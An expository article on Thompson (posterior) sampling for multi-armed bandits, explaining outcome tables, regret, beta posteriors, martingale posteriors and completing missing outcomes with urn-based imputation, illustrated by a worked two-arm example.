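# Posterior Sampling as a Decision Rule: Acting on a Sampled Completion of the Missing Outcomes

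## Repeated choice when only the chosen option's outcome is seen

Posterior sampling is a method for choosing among options whose merits are uncertain. The decision-maker draws one random guess at the unknown facts from the probability distribution that its evidence supports, then does whatever would be best if the guess were true. The earliest version comes from Thompson (1933), *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, which considered clinical trials, where a doctor must keep treating patients while finding out which of two treatments works better. According to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), academics largely ignored the idea for most of eighty years, apart from a few who rediscovered it independently. Companies such as Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn have since used it in advertising and recommendation.

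### The bandit and its outcome table

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest problem the method applies to. Its name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces a machine with several levers, or arms, each of which pays out at random at its own rate. The gambler doesn't know the rates, pulls one arm per round for a fixed number of rounds, the horizon *T*, and wants to collect as much as possible. In practice the arms are usually options such as rival versions of a web page, where a payout is a click from a visitor.

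The problem is hard because the gambler sees only the payout of the pulled arm. Similarly, a website owner who shows a visitor one banner never finds out whether that visitor would have clicked on a different one. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) represents this with an outcome table τ, which has a row for each arm and a column for each round. The entry Yₜ(a) is the outcome that arm *a* would give in round *t*, whether or not anyone pulls it. In round *t* the decision-maker picks an arm, Aₜ, and sees only Yₜ(Aₜ). The rest of that column stays hidden for good. A known function R converts outcomes into rewards; if an outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it can serve as its own reward.

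At the start of round *t*, the decision-maker has a history Hₜ₋₁ of the arms it has pulled and the outcome of each pull. A policy π maps each possible history to the next arm to pull, or to a probability of pulling each arm.

In a very small example, there are two arms, the rewards are 0 or 1, and the horizon is *T* = 4. The decision-maker pulled arm 1 in rounds 1 and 2 and got a 1 and then a 0. In round 3 it pulled arm 2 and got a 1, so it has one choice left.

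| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 1 | 0 | ? | ? |
| Arm 2 | ? | ? | 1 | ? |

Arm 1 has two missing entries and arm 2 has three. Only one of these five can still be observed, and the choice in round 4 determines which.

### Exploring, exploiting and regret

Arm 2 has a perfect record, but it has been pulled only once. Exploiting means pulling the arm that looks best on the evidence so far, and exploring means pulling another arm to learn from its outcome. The two conflict because exploring may give up a reward now, but we learn nothing new about the other arms by exploiting. Scott (2010), in *A modern Bayesian look at the multi-armed bandit*, mentions a shorter name for this conflict, "earn vs learn".

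A greedy policy, which always pulls the arm with the highest estimated success rate, can get stuck on a worse arm. Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms whose true success rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and whose estimates all start at 0.5. Suppose the policy starts with the worst arm, which succeeds twice. Its estimate rises, while those of the two untried arms stay at 0.5. Further pulls bring the estimate towards 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the policy keeps pulling the worst arm and never collects evidence that the others are better.

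A common way to get the policy unstuck is to pull an arm at random in a small fraction of rounds. But this spreads the exploration evenly, so an arm that has already failed hundreds of times gets, on average, as many random pulls as one that has barely been tried.

To compare policies one needs a measure of what they lose. Cai and colleagues use the best single arm in hindsight as the yardstick. For one table τ, the regret per round is

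Δ(π, τ) = maxₐ (1/T) Σₜ R(Yₜ(a)) − (1/T) Σₜ R(Yₜ(Aₜ)),

that is, the average reward along the best row minus the average reward the decision-maker actually collected. (If the policy is itself random, one averages over its randomness too.) Suppose the hidden entries in the example were such that arm 1's full row read 1, 0, 1, 0 and arm 2's read 1, 1, 1, 0. Arm 2 would then average 3/4. The decision-maker has collected 1, 0 and 1 and will get a 0 in round 4 whatever it does, for an average of 1/2, so its regret is 1/4 per round. On a table this short the regret can even be negative, because a decision-maker who switches arms at lucky moments may beat every fixed row.

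*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines regret slightly differently. It compares the arms' true average rewards instead of their realised rows, and adds up the losses over the rounds instead of averaging them. Over a long horizon, the choice between rows and true averages matters little. Both definitions count losses from the first round onwards, which is the reason for using regret. For example, a trial that ends with the right treatment has not done well if it gave most of its patients the wrong one.

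### From prior to posterior

The three observed entries in the table give no information about the other five unless something connects them. The classical way to connect them is a latent parameter, an unobservable quantity that generates the outcomes. In the example, arm 1 has a success rate θ₁ and arm 2 a success rate θ₂, each a fixed number between 0 and 1. Given these rates, every entry in a row is an independent toss of a coin with that row's success rate.

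The decision-maker does not know θ₁ and θ₂, and treats them as random. The prior, p(θ), is the distribution it assigns to them before the first round. The example uses independent uniform priors, so every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible and evidence about one arm does not change beliefs about the other. The posterior, p(θ | Hₜ₋₁), is the distribution of the rates given the history. Bayes' rule produces it by multiplying the prior at each value of θ by the probability of the observed outcomes under that value, then rescaling so that the total is 1.

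Arm 1 produced one success and one failure. If its success rate is θ₁, the probability of that sequence is θ₁(1 − θ₁). The prior is uniform, so the posterior density is proportional to this probability, and rescaling gives 6θ₁(1 − θ₁), which is symmetric about its peak at 1/2. Arm 2 produced one success, which has probability θ₂, so its posterior density is 2θ₂, which rises linearly from 0 at θ₂ = 0 to 2 at θ₂ = 1.

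Both are beta distributions. The density of Beta(α, β) is proportional to θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1), and the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β, so the posterior is Beta(2, 2) for arm 1 and Beta(2, 1) for arm 2.

The predictive distribution is the probability of the next outcome given the outcomes so far. For a known success rate, the chance of success on the next pull is the rate itself, so averaging over the posterior for an unknown rate gives the posterior mean, α/(α + β). This is 2/4 = 1/2 for arm 1 and 2/3 for arm 2. A greedy policy pulls the arm with the higher chance of success, so it would choose arm 2 with certainty.

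The predictive distribution does not reflect how much evidence it is based on. An arm at Beta(500, 500) has a next-outcome probability of 1/2, as arm 1 does, but one more pull would barely change that estimate, while one more pull of arm 1 could shift its estimate to 3/5 or 2/5.

The Bayesian regret of a policy π, written Δ(π), is its expected regret when the success rates are drawn from the prior and the table is drawn from those rates. A policy with low Bayesian regret does well on average over problems drawn from the prior, but it may still do badly on a particular one.

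### Thompson's rule

In each round, the rule now called Thompson sampling draws one success rate from each arm's posterior and pulls the arm whose drawn rate is highest. It then updates that arm's posterior with the observed outcome and draws new rates for all arms in the next round.

In round 4 of the example the decision-maker draws one number from Beta(2, 2) for arm 1 and another from Beta(2, 1) for arm 2. Suppose the number for arm 1 is *x*. The number for arm 2 falls below *x* with probability *x*², the area under the line 2θ up to *x*, and so exceeds it with probability 1 − *x*². Averaging over the possible values of *x* gives the chance that the rule pulls arm 2:

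∫₀¹ 6x(1 − x)(1 − x²) dx = 6 (1/2 − 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5) = 0.70.

The rule pulls arm 2 with probability 0.70 and arm 1 with probability 0.30. Because the draws come from the posteriors, 0.70 is also the posterior probability that arm 2 has the higher success rate. This property is called probability matching.

Thompson started from that probability and did not mention drawn rates. Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, restates the proposal of two years earlier. Let P be the probability that the first treatment is better than the second, and Q = 1 − P. Thompson preferred shifting patients gradually to waiting for overwhelming evidence and then dropping one treatment. A share f(P) of patients gets the first treatment, and the remaining 1 − f(P) get the second. The probability that the first treatment is worse and a patient gets it is Q f(P), and the probability that the second is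 worse and a patient gets it is P (1 − f(P)). These two risks are equal exactly when f(P) = P. In the example each is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This symmetry argument does not depend on how many patients are still to come or what the doctors might learn from them.

Computing P by hand was laborious in the 1930s, so Thompson built a machine to avoid it. He bent a cardboard box lid into a triangle and put ball bearings inside, some of them dulled in copper sulphate so that there were two colours. Each arm gets one more ball than its number of pulls, so the example uses three black balls for arm 1 and two white balls for arm 2. The user shuffles the balls, lets them line up, and reads from the left. The arm to pull is the first to reach one more ball than its number of failures, which means two black balls for arm 1 or one white ball for arm 2. Arm 1 is therefore pulled only if the first two balls are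 both black, which has probability 3/5 × 2/4 = 0.30. Arm 2 is pulled with probability 0.70, in agreement with the integral.

The agreement is exact in general. If three points are placed at random between 0 and 1, the second smallest has the posterior distribution of arm 1's failure rate. If two more are placed at random, the smaller of those two has the posterior distribution of arm 2's failure rate. Shuffling the balls puts the five points in a random order, so one shuffle performs one round of Thompson sampling without any rate being calculated.

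Thompson tried the box on invented treatments. In four runs of 40 trials, one treatment always failed and the other failed about half the time. The useless treatment received 5, 9, 7 and 5 of the trials, where an even split would have given it 20. The rule took longer to favour the better treatment when the failure rates were closer. With rates of 3/4 and 1/2, the worse treatment still received 23 trials out of 100 in one run and 14 in another. These experiments are tiny, but they show the worse treatment's share of trials falling as evidence against it builds up, which is the behaviour that later made the rule popular.

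Russo and colleagues give an example in which the rule also divides its exploration sensibly among the arms. Arms 1 and 2 have each been pulled 1,000 times, with 600 and 400 successes, and arm 3 has been pulled five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling pulls arm 1 with probability about 0.82, arm 3 with probability about 0.18, and arm 2 practically never. Arms 2 and 3 have nearly the same estimated rate, but arm 3 has been pulled so few times that it could still be the best, whereas arm 2 almost certainly isn't.

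Scott notes that in problems more complicated than this one, the probability that each arm is best may have no simple formula, but there is no need to compute it. Drawing the unknown parameters once and taking the best action for that draw selects each arm with the probability that it is best.

Russo and colleagues warn against a common misreading in which the decision-maker draws a plausible next outcome for each arm, a 0 or a 1, instead of a plausible success rate. In the example, that procedure would pull arm 2 with probability 7/12, or about 0.58, if a fair coin breaks ties. More data would not fix this. Suppose that after a million rounds the rates are known to be 0.6 and 0.4. The worse arm would still win 16% of the draws and tie another 48%, so the decision-maker would keep pulling it 40% of the time forever. Rates drawn from such narrow posteriors would almost never rank it first.

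A single outcome is too noisy to stand in for a success rate. But the rate is never observed, and the regret defined above depends only on the entries of the table. Cai and colleagues therefore sample outcomes instead of a rate. They sample all the missing entries conditional on the history, then pull the arm that does best in the completed table.

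## Uncertainty as missing outcomes

In round 4 of the example, the decision-maker does not know whether arm 2 is better than arm 1. The classical explanation is that it does not know arm 2's success rate, θ₂. Another is that it is missing data, since it has seen only the round 3 entry of arm 2's row. Someone who could see the whole row would know exactly how well arm 2 does over the horizon and would not need θ₂.

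Cai and colleagues treat the missing entries as the source of uncertainty. They still have to supply a probability model, but instead of a prior and a likelihood (the chance of the outcomes given the parameter), they use a joint distribution over the outcomes, which assigns a probability to every way the table could turn out.

A forecast of the next outcome alone would not be enough, as Cai and colleagues show with two coins. One coin is fair, and the other has the same unknown face on both sides. The next toss of either coin lands heads with probability 1/2. The coins differ only in the joint distribution of their tosses, since one toss of the double-faced coin reveals all its later tosses, while one toss of the fair coin reveals nothing about the next.

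### What the latent parameter stands for

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that probabilities belong to events somebody could observe, and a success rate is not such an event. In 1937 he proved a theorem that explains why people can calculate with success rates all the same. It concerns an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that is exchangeable, which means that any finite stretch of outcomes has the same probability in whatever order one lists them. For every such sequence there is exactly one distribution Π on the numbers from 0 to 1 for which a stretch of *n* outcomes with *s* successes has probability

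P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θˢ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dΠ(θ).

The right-hand side describes drawing a success rate θ from the prior Π and then tossing a coin with that rate *n* times. So anyone who judges only that the order of the outcomes carries no information has already committed to a latent parameter and a prior for it.

Nobody has to believe that such a draw took place. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, discuss an urn that holds balls of two colours in unknown proportion. An observer who finds the order of the draws uninformative can calculate as if someone had first picked the proportion at random, although it is fixed. Exchangeability describes the observer's information rather than the physical process.

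The theorem also gives the parameter a meaning in terms of outcomes. In an infinite exchangeable sequence, the share of successes and the forecast for the next outcome both converge, with probability one, to the same number, θ. Uncertainty about θ₂ is therefore uncertainty about where the share of successes would settle if arm 2's row went on forever.

The mathematician Joseph Doob proved a result in 1949 that makes this usable. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) explain it through simulation in *Martingale posterior distributions*. Suppose one draws the next outcome from the Bayesian predictive distribution, updates the posterior as if the draw were real, and repeats these steps without end. The posterior mean then converges to a random number whose distribution is the ordinary posterior for θ. The argument relies on the posterior mean being a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value,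 given everything so far, equals its present value.

Their example shows how the uncertainty adds up. The outcomes have a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. After *n* outcomes the posterior mean mₙ is their sum divided by *n* + 1, and the posterior variance is 1/(*n* + 1). An imputed outcome Y comes from a normal distribution with mean mₙ and variance 1 + 1/(*n* + 1), and it moves the posterior mean by (Y − mₙ)/(*n* + 2). The average move is zero. Its variance is

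(1 + 1/(*n* + 1)) / (*n* + 2)² = 1/(*n* + 1) − 1/(*n* + 2).

The moves are uncorrelated, so their variances add. In the sum over all later steps, everything cancels except 1/(*n* + 1), which is exactly the posterior variance. Fong and colleagues started from ten real outcomes and imputed 1,000 more on each path, and the endpoints closely matched the posterior. By the same sum, those 1,000 imputations account for about 99% of the variance.

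Doob also proved that, for a set of parameter values with prior probability 1, the posterior closes in on the true value given enough real data. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) stresses that the theorem guarantees nothing if the true value lies outside that set, however much data arrives.

### Outcomes that nobody will ever see

Doob's imputed outcomes are in the future. Arm 2's row also has gaps in rounds 1 and 2, which are over, so no one will find out what arm 2 would have given then. The statistician Donald Rubin studied such gaps in his work on causal effects from the 1970s. A patient has one outcome with a treatment and another without it, and a doctor sees at most one of them. The treatment's effect on that patient is the difference between the two, so finding it is a missing-data problem.

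Rubin also developed multiple imputation, a method for surveys and other datasets with missing values. The analyst fills in the missing values several times with random draws instead of once with best guesses. The differences between the completed datasets show how much the missing values matter. Cai and colleagues apply the same idea to the outcome table, imputing both the future entries and the lost ones.

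### Filling in the table one entry at a time

Their sampler works as follows.

1. Copy the observed entries into an empty table.
2. Pick any missing entry and draw a value for it from its distribution given every entry now in the table.
3. Write the value into the table and treat it from then on as if it were real data.
4. When no gaps remain, compute the quantity of interest from the full table.

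Each run gives one posterior sample of the quantity of interest, such as a row's average reward or the best action on the completed table. The spread of these samples over many runs shows how uncertain the quantity is.

Arm 2 is small enough to work through by hand. With the uniform prior, the predictive probability of a success is (1 + *s*)/(2 + *n*) after *s* successes in *n* outcomes. A Pólya urn reproduces this rule. The urn starts with one green ball and one red ball, and gains a green ball for each success seen and a red ball for each failure. Arm 2 has had one success, so its urn holds two green balls and one red. Each missing entry is filled in by drawing a ball, writing 1 for green or 0 for red, and putting the ball back with another of the same colour.

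Arm 2's row is missing three entries. All three are successes with probability 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 0.4, and all three are failures with probability 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 0.1. One success and two failures can come in three orders, each with probability 4/60, for a total of 0.2. Two successes and one failure can also come in three orders, each with probability 6/60, for a total of 0.3. With the real success in round 3, the row has 1, 2, 3 or 4 successes with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

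Drawing θ₂ from its posterior density 2θ and tossing a coin with that success rate three times also gives three successes with probability ∫₀¹ 2θ × θ³ dθ = 2/5. In the urn, the extra ball accounts for the uncertainty about θ₂. Without it, the entries would be independent, each a success with probability 2/3. The forecast for each entry would be unchanged, but the chances of three successes and of three failures would be too low, at about 0.30 and 0.04.

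The urn also illustrates Doob's result. If the row had *N* entries instead of four, again with one success seen, it would contain *s* successes in total with probability 2*s*/(*N*(*N* + 1)). As *N* grows, the chance that the share of successes is at most *x* approaches *x*², which is the posterior probability that θ₂ is at most *x*.

The proof that the sampler is exact for any finite table takes a few lines. Write *o* for the observed entries and m₁, …, mₖ for the missing ones, in the order in which the sampler fills them. It produces a particular completion with probability

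p(m₁ | o) × p(m₂ | o, m₁) × … × p(mₖ | o, m₁, …, mₖ₋₁).

Each factor is a ratio. For example, p(m₂ | o, m₁) equals p(o, m₁, m₂)/p(o, m₁). When we multiply the factors, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving p(o, m₁, …, mₖ)/p(o), which by the chain rule is the probability of the missing entries given the observed ones.

The history includes the decision-maker's past pulls as well as the outcomes. A policy chooses each pull using only the earlier history and perhaps some randomness independent of the table. The past pulls therefore have the same probability under every table that agrees with the observed entries, and this common factor cancels when we condition on the history. The completed table is thus an exact posterior sample, and any quantity computed from it is an exact sample from that quantity's posterior.

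The argument requires only that all its conditional distributions come from a single joint distribution. It does not need a success rate or exchangeable rounds. Some tables have no success rate. Suppose that exactly two of arm 2's four entries are successes, placed at random. After one success, only one remains among the other three entries, so the chance of success in each falls from 1/2 to 1/3. No mixture of coin tosses behaves like this, because observing a success can only raise the estimate of a coin's success rate or leave it unchanged. The sampler still works here, and every completion it draws has exactly two successes.

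### Martingale posteriors

Fong and colleagues turn Doob's result into a general method of inference. The statistician chooses a rule for forecasting the next observation after any amount of data, instead of writing down a prior and a likelihood. They require the rule to make the observations conditionally identically distributed (c.i.d.), which means that given the data so far, every later observation has the same distribution as the next one. Equivalently, the forecast must be a martingale. Arm 2's urn meets this requirement because its forecast of 2/3 will rise to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and fall to 1/2 with probability 1/3, which averages to 2/3.

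This condition ensures that the forecasts along each simulated path converge to a limiting distribution, and that this limit, averaged over paths, equals the forecast from the real data alone. Imputed observations contain no new information, so they should add spread without shifting the estimate on average. Every exchangeable sequence is c.i.d., but the converse does not hold.

Predictive resampling, Fong and colleagues' sampling procedure, starts from *n* real observations and draws new ones from a forecast, one at a time, updating the forecast after each draw, until the dataset reaches some large size *N*. It then computes the statistic of interest on the whole dataset. Repeating this many times gives draws from what they call the martingale posterior. The statistic need not be a parameter of any model. For example, Li and Wade (2026), in *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal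 Posterior Summarisation*, use the division of the observations into clusters, which they recompute for each simulated distribution. If the forecasts come from an ordinary Bayesian model and the statistic is that model's parameter, the result is the ordinary posterior.

Rubin's Bayesian bootstrap of 1981 is the simplest case. It forecasts the next observation by picking at random from the observations so far, so its urn holds one ball for each real observation and no starting balls. For arm 2, that urn contains a single green ball, so every completion is all successes and one pull produces complete certainty. Yung, Lee and Fong (2025) demonstrate a similar fault in *Moment Martingale Posteriors for Semiparametric Predictive Bayes*, using seven observations from a skewed distribution whose 95th percentile was 10.8. The Bayesian bootstrap put most of the posterior probability for that percentile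 on one observed value near 10.

Their remedy is to mix the observed data with a fitted parametric model whose weight shrinks as data accumulate. The green and red balls initially in arm 2's urn have a similar effect. The urn's forecast, (1 + *s*)/(2 + *n*), is a weighted average of 1/2 and the observed share *s*/*n*, with weights proportional to 2 and *n*.

*Martingale Posterior Cox Processes* (2026) extends the method to point processes, which describe events scattered over time or space, and *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) extends it to directions. Regression raises a new difficulty, because one has to impute the explanatory variables before the outcomes. Under standard assumptions, the ordinary posterior for the regression coefficients does not depend on how those variables are distributed. *On the design distribution for predictive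 Bayesian regression* (2026) examines how a martingale posterior can depend on the distribution chosen for them.

Another line of work weakens the martingale condition. According to *TabMGP* (2025), which uses a pretrained transformer for its forecasts, the name martingale posterior is "somewhat of a misnomer", since any rule whose forecasts converge will produce a posterior. *Weak convergence of predictive distributions* (2025) studies, among other rules, quasi-martingales, whose expected drifts add up to a finite total. Without the martingale condition, the forecasts may still converge, but imputation can shift the centre of the posterior as well as spread it out.

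Even a rule that meets the condition can produce the wrong amount of spread. Wang, Fong and Frazier (2026), in *Bagged Martingale Posteriors*, simulated a regression in which the forecasting model was wrong, and the 95% intervals contained the true coefficient 78.5% of the time. The width of the interval depends on how variable the imputed data are, while the error of the estimate depends on how variable the real data are, and a wrong model makes these differ. They correct for this by starting each path from a random resample of the real data instead of the data themselves. This requires no extra simulation, and the resulting intervals tend to be too wide.

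The exactness proof for the finite table guarantees only a correct sample from the chosen joint distribution, so a poor choice gives an exact sample from the wrong posterior.

### Does the forecast hide a prior?

Choosing an exchangeable forecasting rule still means choosing a prior, since de Finetti's theorem attaches exactly one prior to each such rule. Fortini and Petrone cite a sharper result for binary data, due to Persi Diaconis and Donald Ylvisaker, that the prior must be a beta distribution if the forecast is always a linear function of the observed average. Anyone who uses arm 2's urn therefore implicitly adopts the uniform prior.

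Rossell (2023), in *Discussion of Martingale Posterior Distributions*, makes the point for the method as a whole, since dividing a posterior by the likelihood recovers a prior. For the Bayesian bootstrap with binary data, the recovered prior is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is concentrated near 0 and 1. This explains why the Bayesian bootstrap gave arm 2 probability 1 after a single success. In general the recovered prior can depend on the data. Updating then lacks the coherence of ordinary Bayesian updating, and the order and grouping of the evidence can change the result. Rossell notes that Fong and colleagues never claimed to do without a prior. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* uses "prior-free" to mean only that nobody writes down a prior for the parameter.

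The disagreement is about which assumption is easier to state well. Fong and colleagues prefer forecasts because they concern things one can observe, whereas a parameter may have no meaning outside its model. Rossell replies that a prior on parameters is often easier to state well. In regression, a prior on the coefficients implies a prior on R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the regression explains, and people find this easier to think about than a full set of forecasts. For a single arm with binary outcomes, the choice hardly matters because each description can be converted exactly into the other. Forecasts have a clearer advantage when the outcomes are complicated and no one can write down a sensible parameter.

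### When the order of filling in matters

By the chain rule, the sampler can fill in the missing outcomes in any order, provided that it draws each one from the correct conditional distribution. A rule that forecasts only the next outcome does not directly supply all of these distributions. For example, arm 2's only observed outcome is a success in round 3, so filling in round 1 requires the probability of a success in round 1 given a success in round 3. The sampler can instead place the observed outcome first and use the rule to forecast the rest. This shortcut is exact if the outcomes are exchangeable, because their joint probability then does not depend on their order.

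If a forecasting rule violates exchangeability, its forecast can depend on the order of the outcomes. Suppose the forecast starts at 1/2 and moves one third of the way towards each new outcome. Like the urn's forecast, it is a martingale and equals 2/3 after one success. If the next two outcomes are a success and then a failure, it moves to 14/27, or about 0.52. If the failure comes first, it moves to 17/27, or about 0.63. The urn's forecast is 3/5 in either order.

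The table compares the number of successes in arm 2's row under the two rules. The last line comes from applying the moving rule in time order to every possible row, keeping the rows with a success in round 3, and rescaling their probabilities.

| Successes in arm 2's row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Moving rule, observed success placed first | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
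| Moving rule, observed success in round 3 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

With the moving rule, the shortcut nearly doubles the chance of a row with only one success. The exact answer can still be found by working backwards from round 3. *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* (2022) considers it reasonable to give recent outcomes more weight if the forecaster thinks that older observations should count for less. In that case the position of an outcome is evidence, and the shortcut ignores it.

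Fortini and Petrone give two conditions for exchangeability. The forecast must not depend on the order of past outcomes, and swapping the next two outcomes must not change their joint probability. The moving rule meets the second condition but not the first. Averaging a rule over several orderings of the data is a common way to reduce its dependence on any one ordering, but it does not make the rule exchangeable. *Quasi-Bayes Meets Vines* (Huk, Steel and colleagues, 2024) averages over ten. Cai and colleagues avoid the problem in their practical algorithm by assuming that each arm's true outcomes are exchangeable.

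The first two lines of the table have the same average, 3 successes, but different spreads. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*, prove that this can always happen, because the martingale condition alone determines the mean of the posterior but not its shape. In their example, four components each have a 10% chance of failure. If the failure rate is known to be 10%, all four fail with probability 0.0001. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, that probability is more than six times higher. This criticism applies only when someone specifies the martingale condition alone. A complete forecasting rule determines every joint probability through the chain rule, so the substantive assumption is the choice of rule, which the martingale condition helps check.

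### A finite table or an infinite population

Cai and colleagues complete a table with *T* columns, while Fong and colleagues usually aim at an infinite population. The right choice depends on whom the question is about. If a website will show a banner to 10,000 more visitors, the question is about those visitors. A trial meant to guide the treatment of all future patients has no obvious final patient, so an infinite population better describes what its doctors want to know. Fong and colleagues point out that if a population really has *N* members, stopping at *N* gives the correct uncertainty, not an approximation.

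The infinite version also assumes that the forecasts converge and that their limit determines the quantity of interest. Rossell objects that the limit sometimes does not determine it. In a regression that gains terms as the data grow, with many more terms than observations, uncertainty about the coefficients can remain even after infinitely many outcomes. This cannot happen in a finite table, because the quantity of interest is a function of its entries.

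In practice one also has to stop at some finite *N*. In the normal example, this leaves out a fraction (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1) of the posterior variance. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026) uses *N* = 10*n*, which would leave out about a tenth there. The theory of Wang and colleagues requires *N* to be much larger than *n* to the power 3/2, which for 10,000 observations means well over a million.

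For arm 2 the two versions give different numbers. The expected success rate is 2/3, but the expected average of its four-entry row is 3/4, because the success in round 3 is already one of the four entries. The difference shrinks as the horizon grows and is negligible in a table with thousands of columns, but with four columns it can affect which arm a completion favours.

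## The oracle action, or what one would do with complete data

To choose an arm from a complete table, the decision-maker needs a fixed rule, called the oracle map. This is a function A* that assigns exactly one action to every possible complete table. The oracle action A*(τ) is the action that A* assigns to the true table τ. This action stays unknown while entries are missing, but the decision-maker can apply A* to a completion and take the resulting action immediately.

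Cai and colleagues use the arm with the highest average over the whole table. An arm's average is

μₐ(τ) = (1/T) Σₜ R(Yₜ(a)),

and A*(τ) is the arm with the largest μₐ(τ). Someone who held the full table in advance could pull this arm in every round and would have no reason to explore. The real decision-maker draws a new completion in each round, pulls the arm that does best on it, and throws the completion away, so that only real outcomes carry over to the next round. It therefore pulls each arm with the posterior probability that this arm is the oracle action, as the next section proves.

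The map has to return exactly one action even when two rows have the same average, so Cai and colleagues assume some fixed way of breaking ties, such as taking the arm with the lower number. The tie-break changes how often the decision-maker pulls each arm but not the oracle's reward, because tied rows are equally good over the whole table.

### The designer chooses the map

Complete data settle what happened under each arm, but somebody still has to decide what counts as doing best. Mukherjee, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control*, define the oracle map by empirical risk minimisation. A loss ℓ(x, d) measures how badly decision *x* turns out when the outcome is *d*, and the oracle action is the *x* with the smallest average loss over the completed outcomes:

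x̂(d₁, …, d_T) = argminₓ (1/T) Σₜ ℓ(x, dₜ).

If the loss is the negative of the reward, the oracle action is the arm with the highest average reward in the completed data. In the problem of how much stock to order, it is a quantile of the completed demand.

Sometimes the decision-maker learns something about each round before choosing, such as the features of the next visitor to a website. The best use of complete data is then to fit a policy that maps features to arms. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lets the designer pick a class of policies and a criterion for fitting one of them to the full table. The class does not have to contain the best possible policy, and the fitting can include constraints on resources or fairness.

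The criterion can change the answer even when the data are complete. One that Zhang and colleagues mention is least squares, which takes the gap between the chosen arm's reward and the best reward available in that round, squares it, and adds up the squares. Suppose that two arms have these rewards, and that the policy must use the same arm throughout:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Average | Sum of squared gaps |
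|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.12 |
| Arm B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.525 | 0.25 |

Arm B has the higher average, but least squares selects arm A because squaring makes arm B's one large miss outweigh arm A's three small ones. When every reward is 0 or 1, the two criteria agree because every miss has the same size.

The policy class matters too. In a simulated news-recommendation task, Zhang and colleagues compared logistic policies with a more flexible class built from decision trees. With the full table, the best tree policy did much better than the best logistic one. The sampling algorithm, which had to learn from its own pulls, improved only moderately when it used trees. A richer class contains a better policy, but finding it takes more data.

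Regret measured against an oracle map doesn't show whether the map was well chosen. For example, if the map returns arm 1 for every table, the sampling rule always pulls arm 1 and has zero regret against that map, however bad arm 1 is.

### The two-arm example, completed

In the example, arm 2's completed row has 1, 2, 3 or 4 successes with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Arm 1 has had one success and one failure, so its urn holds two green balls and two red ones. Its row has two missing entries, which are both successes with probability 2/4 × 3/5 = 0.3 and both failures with the same probability. Arm 1's completed row therefore has 1, 2 or 3 successes with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

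The priors for the two arms are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

| | Arm 2: 1 success | Arm 2: 2 | Arm 2: 3 | Arm 2: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1: 1 success | 0.03 (tie) | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Arm 1: 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 (tie) | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Arm 1: 3 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 (tie) | 0.12 |

Arm 2 has the better row with probability 0.67 (the cells to the right of the ties), arm 1 has the better row with probability 0.13 (the cells to the left), and the rows tie with probability 0.20. The decision-maker therefore pulls arm 2 with probability 0.67 if ties go to arm 1, 0.87 if they go to arm 2, and 0.77 if a fair coin decides.

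### Why success rates give a different answer

Thompson sampling with success rates uses the same two posteriors, but its oracle action is to pull the arm with the higher success rate. It pulls arm 2 with probability 0.70. This is the usual version of the rule, and *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) analyses it for rewards of 0 and 1.

The higher row and the higher rate do not always belong to the same arm, because four outcomes are too few to settle a rate. Among completions in which arm 2 has the better row, arm 2 also has the higher success rate with probability 0.85. If arm 1 has the better row, arm 2 still has the higher rate with probability 0.23. Tied rows lead to identical posteriors, so the probability is then exactly 1/2. Putting these together recovers the answer of the success-rate rule:

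0.67 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.13 × 0.23 ≈ 0.70.

Chance in the missing entries moves the finite answer towards 1/2, since luck can put either row ahead. But the observed outcomes move it towards arm 2, whose observed success already fills a quarter of its row. With four columns and ties broken by a fair coin, the second effect is larger.

Both effects fade as the table gets longer. Suppose that the horizon is *T* and the decision-maker has seen the same three outcomes. The urns then give a tie with probability exactly 1/(*T* + 1), and the other probabilities approach those for the success rates:

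| Horizon | Arm 2's row is better | Tie | Arm 1's row is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.670 | 0.200 | 0.130 |
| 10 | 0.684 | 0.091 | 0.225 |
| 100 | 0.698 | 0.010 | 0.292 |
| 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.001 | 0.299 |
| Success rates | 0.700 | 0 | 0.300 |

By the law of large numbers, each row's average converges to that arm's success rate. At a horizon of 1,000, the tie-break changes the probability of pulling arm 2 by at most 0.001.

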